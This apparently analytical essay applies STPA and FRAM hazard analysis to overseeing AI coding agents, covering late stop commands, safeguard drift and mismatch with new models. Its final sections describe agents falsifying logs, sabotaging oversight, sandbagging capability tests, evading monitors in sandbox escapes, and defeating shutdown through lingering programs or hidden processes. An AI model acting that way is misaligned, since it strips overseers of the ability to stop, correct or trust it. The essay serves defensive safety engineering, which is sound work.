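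### A stop command that comes too late

For the STPA itself, Carlucci and colleagues used a much simpler control structure, with seven control actions and 22 unsafe versions of those actions. They highlight an unsafe version in which the safety team stops the agent only after it has produced harmful output. They used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios for the whole analysis, then grouped these into 35 general types. Four of these types apply to the late stop. The remedies below are illustrations.

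| Why the stop comes too late | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| Staff see the danger but must wait for approval | Let the person on duty stop the agent without asking |
| The alert waits in a queue or gets lost | Set a maximum age for alerts, and pause the agent if they exceed it |
| Routine messages bury the alert | Send serious alerts through a separate channel |
| Automated systems have already used the harmful output | Hold the agent's output until somebody has checked it |

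The delay before human review can be longer than the 30 minutes given in the public documents, because that period starts when an interaction ends, and some agents work for hours or a whole day. If an agent copies a password one hour into an eight-hour session, and the monitor examines the session only when it ends, a reviewer will learn of the copying about seven and a half hours after it happened. Automatic filters can block some dangerous actions immediately, but in the composite document, the developer has not evaluated these filters against the specific risks it has identified.

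The Hugging Face breach is a real example of late feedback. According to Porcaro, Reuters reported that OpenAI did not realise it was responsible until nearly a week later, after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Having the authority to stop an agent doesn't help much if the person who holds it doesn't know the agent has broken into another company. The report does not establish whether an alert was missing, delayed or overlooked, and each would need a different remedy.

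Carlucci and colleagues link the late stop to three hazards, including a mismatch between safeguards and capabilities. They do not link it to the agent acting faster than people can detect and intervene, which seems to be the hazard that fits best. Their constraint for that hazard is also badly worded. It requires the delay in oversight to be "shorter than the AI system's operational velocity", which compares a time with a speed. A usable version would require the delay to be shorter than the time between an unsafe action and the harm it causes.

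The backup constraint is better. If oversight falls behind, the company must slow the agent down or hold back its output until oversight catches up. A car follows the same principle when it slows down because its sensors cannot detect far enough ahead.

### When do safeguards match a model?

The hazard they examine most closely is "Safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy level of the deployed model". Like the hazard in the car example, it depends on how two things compare. A gap of 40 metres is enough at 19 m/s but not at 20, and a sandbox (a restricted environment for running an agent) may contain one model but not its successor. If a company installs the successor without changing its safeguards, it can enter the hazardous state immediately, though months may pass before anything goes wrong.

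For the car, however, a formula gives the required distance. No comparable formula exists for safeguards, so "match" has the same problem as "unsafe" in "aircraft experiences unsafe flight". Engineers could replace the word with a test. For example, they could call the state hazardous if the agent, when instructed to get a harmful change past the safeguards, succeeds in more than 1 percent of attempts. By the 3/n rule, they would need about 300 failed attempts in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that the success rate was no higher than 1 percent. They would have to repeat the test for every new model and every significant change to the safeguards. The test also assumes that the model performs as well as it can.

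The STPA omits the control action that leads most directly to this hazard, which is deploying a new model. The seven control actions it lists include stopping the agent and changing its permissions. An analyst who added deployment would quickly see that it is unsafe when nobody has checked the monitors against the new model. The STECA model does include decisions about deployment, so the omission probably comes from simplifying the diagram. The missing handover in Sulaman and colleagues' braking study is the same kind of gap.

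Another of the eight hazards is that people receive critical monitoring data that only automated tools have filtered. Read literally, this describes the monitoring system's normal operation, in which one AI model flags suspicious sessions and another stage filters them before people see any. Leveson and Thomas don't count a state as a hazard if the system needs to be in it to do its job, such as an aircraft being in flight. The corresponding constraint is more sensible, because it requires only that people can also get the unfiltered data. A company could meet it by letting reviewers read a random sample of complete sessions.

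### Safeguards that drift

The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) deals with harm that can develop even when every control works as intended. Analysts describe the work as a set of functions, such as writing code or reviewing it. Each function has up to six aspects: its input, its output, the conditions it needs before starting, the resources it uses, the rules that control it, and its timing. The output of one function may be the input or the rule for another. Analysts then consider what happens if several functions vary at once, each within its normal range.

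Carlucci and colleagues modelled six functions and found four patterns:

- **Correlated drift:** Under the same pressure to work faster, staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that never seem to find anything, and review more code in the same time.
- **Model replacement:** A new model behaves differently from the old one, but the monitors are still set up for the old one.
- **Saturation of the code:** The agent's work gradually fills the code, tests and documentation, so its habits become the standard for judging its later work.
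- **Anchored review:** The reviewer reads the agent's explanation before or alongside the code, and ends up confirming the explanation instead of checking the code independently.

A small calculation shows why correlated drift is dangerous. Suppose each of four independent safeguards misses 10 percent of harmful changes. All four will miss about one harmful change in 10,000. If each safeguard slips slightly and misses 20 percent, the rate rises to 16 in 10,000. If they also start to miss the same kinds of change, it could approach one in five. No single safeguard has changed much, so a manager who checked them separately might not be alarmed.

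Human review of code can become less thorough even if the written policy stays the same. A team with 40 hours a week to review 200 changes can spend 12 minutes on each. If agents raise the number to 600, it has four minutes for each. Carlucci and colleagues therefore want developers to track the amount of agent-written code relative to reviewers' capacity, the time from alert to intervention, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. They suggest publishing summaries and giving the full figures to an auditor in confidence, because the details could help an attacker.

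These patterns are plausible, but nobody has yet shown that they occur at any particular developer. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but public documents mostly describe how they are supposed to work. Carlucci and colleagues also had to set aside FRAM's usual assumption that technology behaves consistently, because an AI agent may handle the same task differently each time. They dropped two further patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was ordinary software maintenance, which makes the remaining four somewhat more credible.

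### What model tests cannot reveal

Supporters argue that these methods find problems that model tests cannot. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) pointed out that the leading companies had published safety frameworks with capability thresholds but had not described any structured way of identifying hazards in detail. In his talk *STPA & AI Control* (2025), he used the example of an agent that might leak sensitive code, and argued that STPA can draw attention to organisational and human factors that people often overlook.

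Model tests can't reveal some of the problems in how a developer oversees its model, such as nobody having the authority to pause it or reviewers having only four minutes for each change. OpenAI has accepted part of this argument. Its September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, cover operational practices as well as technical safeguards, though the company admits that these safety cases are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

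It is less clear that finding these problems requires STPA, STECA or FRAM. Carlucci and colleagues rejected FMEA, HAZOP and fault trees on methodological grounds without trying them on the same company. An experienced auditor with a list of responsibilities might also have noticed that four had no owner. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would probably identify different hazards, and they do not rank their own because they lack data on how often each problem occurs. A developer with incident records could compare the methods and rank the hazards.

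### Undefined boundaries and uses

Long (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. He argues that engineers who apply their usual methods to advanced AI immediately run into unsolved scientific problems in "agent foundations", roughly the theory of what agents are and how they pursue goals. Long is a doctoral student in the safety research community at the University of York, where researchers developed AMLAS and SACE.

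As Long explains, the usual methods depend on a system boundary, a set of operating conditions, a definition of harm and an intended use. All of these are hard to specify for a general-purpose model. For instance, if an agent starts a program on someone else's server, it is unclear whether that program is part of the system. The developer is responsible for it in some sense but may be unable to turn it off.

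One of Carlucci and colleagues' constraints shows the problem with operating conditions. It forbids giving the AI tasks outside its "validated operational profile" and requires the company to define the limits of that profile. A carmaker can define these limits as "motorways, by day, in good weather". For a coding agent, "routine software tasks" could include anything from correcting a spelling mistake to changing the login system, and a task may turn from one into the other while the agent is working on it.

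Analysts can avoid much of this difficulty by studying one use at a time, as Carlucci and colleagues did. A coding agent inside one company has identifiable users, permissions and supervisors, so the system boundary is clear enough to produce useful requirements. But those requirements do not carry over to the same model when it gives medical advice. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, no single organisation oversees its use, and most of the controllers in the diagram are missing. Analysts can apply the method to many uses of general-purpose AI, but they cannot yet use it to analyse a model for every use at once.

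### An agent that works against its controllers

A former risk modeller at the UK AI Security Institute borrowed the title of Leveson's book for *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay about loss of control. The essay supports the systems approach but notes that AI, unlike ordinary machinery, can "act back" on the people and organisations meant to control it. An agent could falsify its logs, sabotage the research used to oversee it, or influence politicians who might regulate it. If AI replaces researchers, a company will also have fewer people who might notice and report a problem.

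This breaks the assumption that errors in feedback are not deliberate. In the braking example, the readings were late, but not because anything was trying to cause a crash. FRAM likewise assumes that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions, and Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that an agent deliberately evading its monitors would violate this assumption.

STPA is more flexible because analysts can list deception as a cause of wrong feedback, as Barrett and colleagues do. Gautham and colleagues' braking study also included an attacker who delayed the readings. But an outside attacker usually has to break into a system, while the agent is already inside it and may have helped write the monitoring software.

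Under the formal definition given earlier, a state is hazardous if, whatever the controllers do, something in the set E of possible events leads to a loss. An analyst could include the agent's own behaviour in E, treating the agent as an opponent, and then ask whether the controllers can prevent a loss against the worst behaviour the agent is capable of.

That is a sensible question, but E still needs a limit. Engineers can set one for the car ahead by measuring how hard it can brake. For an AI agent, the limit has to come from tests of its capabilities, and a strategic agent might deliberately perform badly on them. Hazard analysis needs the results of these tests to define the worst case, so it cannot replace them.

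In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that recent models, when told to escape weak simulated sandboxes, more often evaded a monitor that was shown only their actions. It also reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. A model that suspects a test does not necessarily behave differently, but developers can no longer assume that good behaviour in a test predicts good behaviour elsewhere. This weakens any estimate of whether their safeguards match the model.

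STPA still produces useful requirements in this situation. Several of Carlucci and colleagues' loss scenarios concern ways that a stop command could fail against an uncooperative agent:

| How the stop could fail | Requirement it suggests |
|---|---|
| The shutdown procedure needs the agent's cooperation | Cut off its computing power from outside |
| Programs the agent started keep running | Track and stop everything it has launched |
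| The agent keeps using an old login after losing permission | Make old logins stop working immediately |
| The agent acts quickly when it detects the stop command | Block its access before sending the command |

Engineers can test each of these requirements without knowing the agent's goals. For example, they can start a harmless program under the agent's account, give the stop command and check whether the program is still running. A strategic agent could still find a workaround that nobody has listed, such as hiding a program in a place the tracking software does not monitor.
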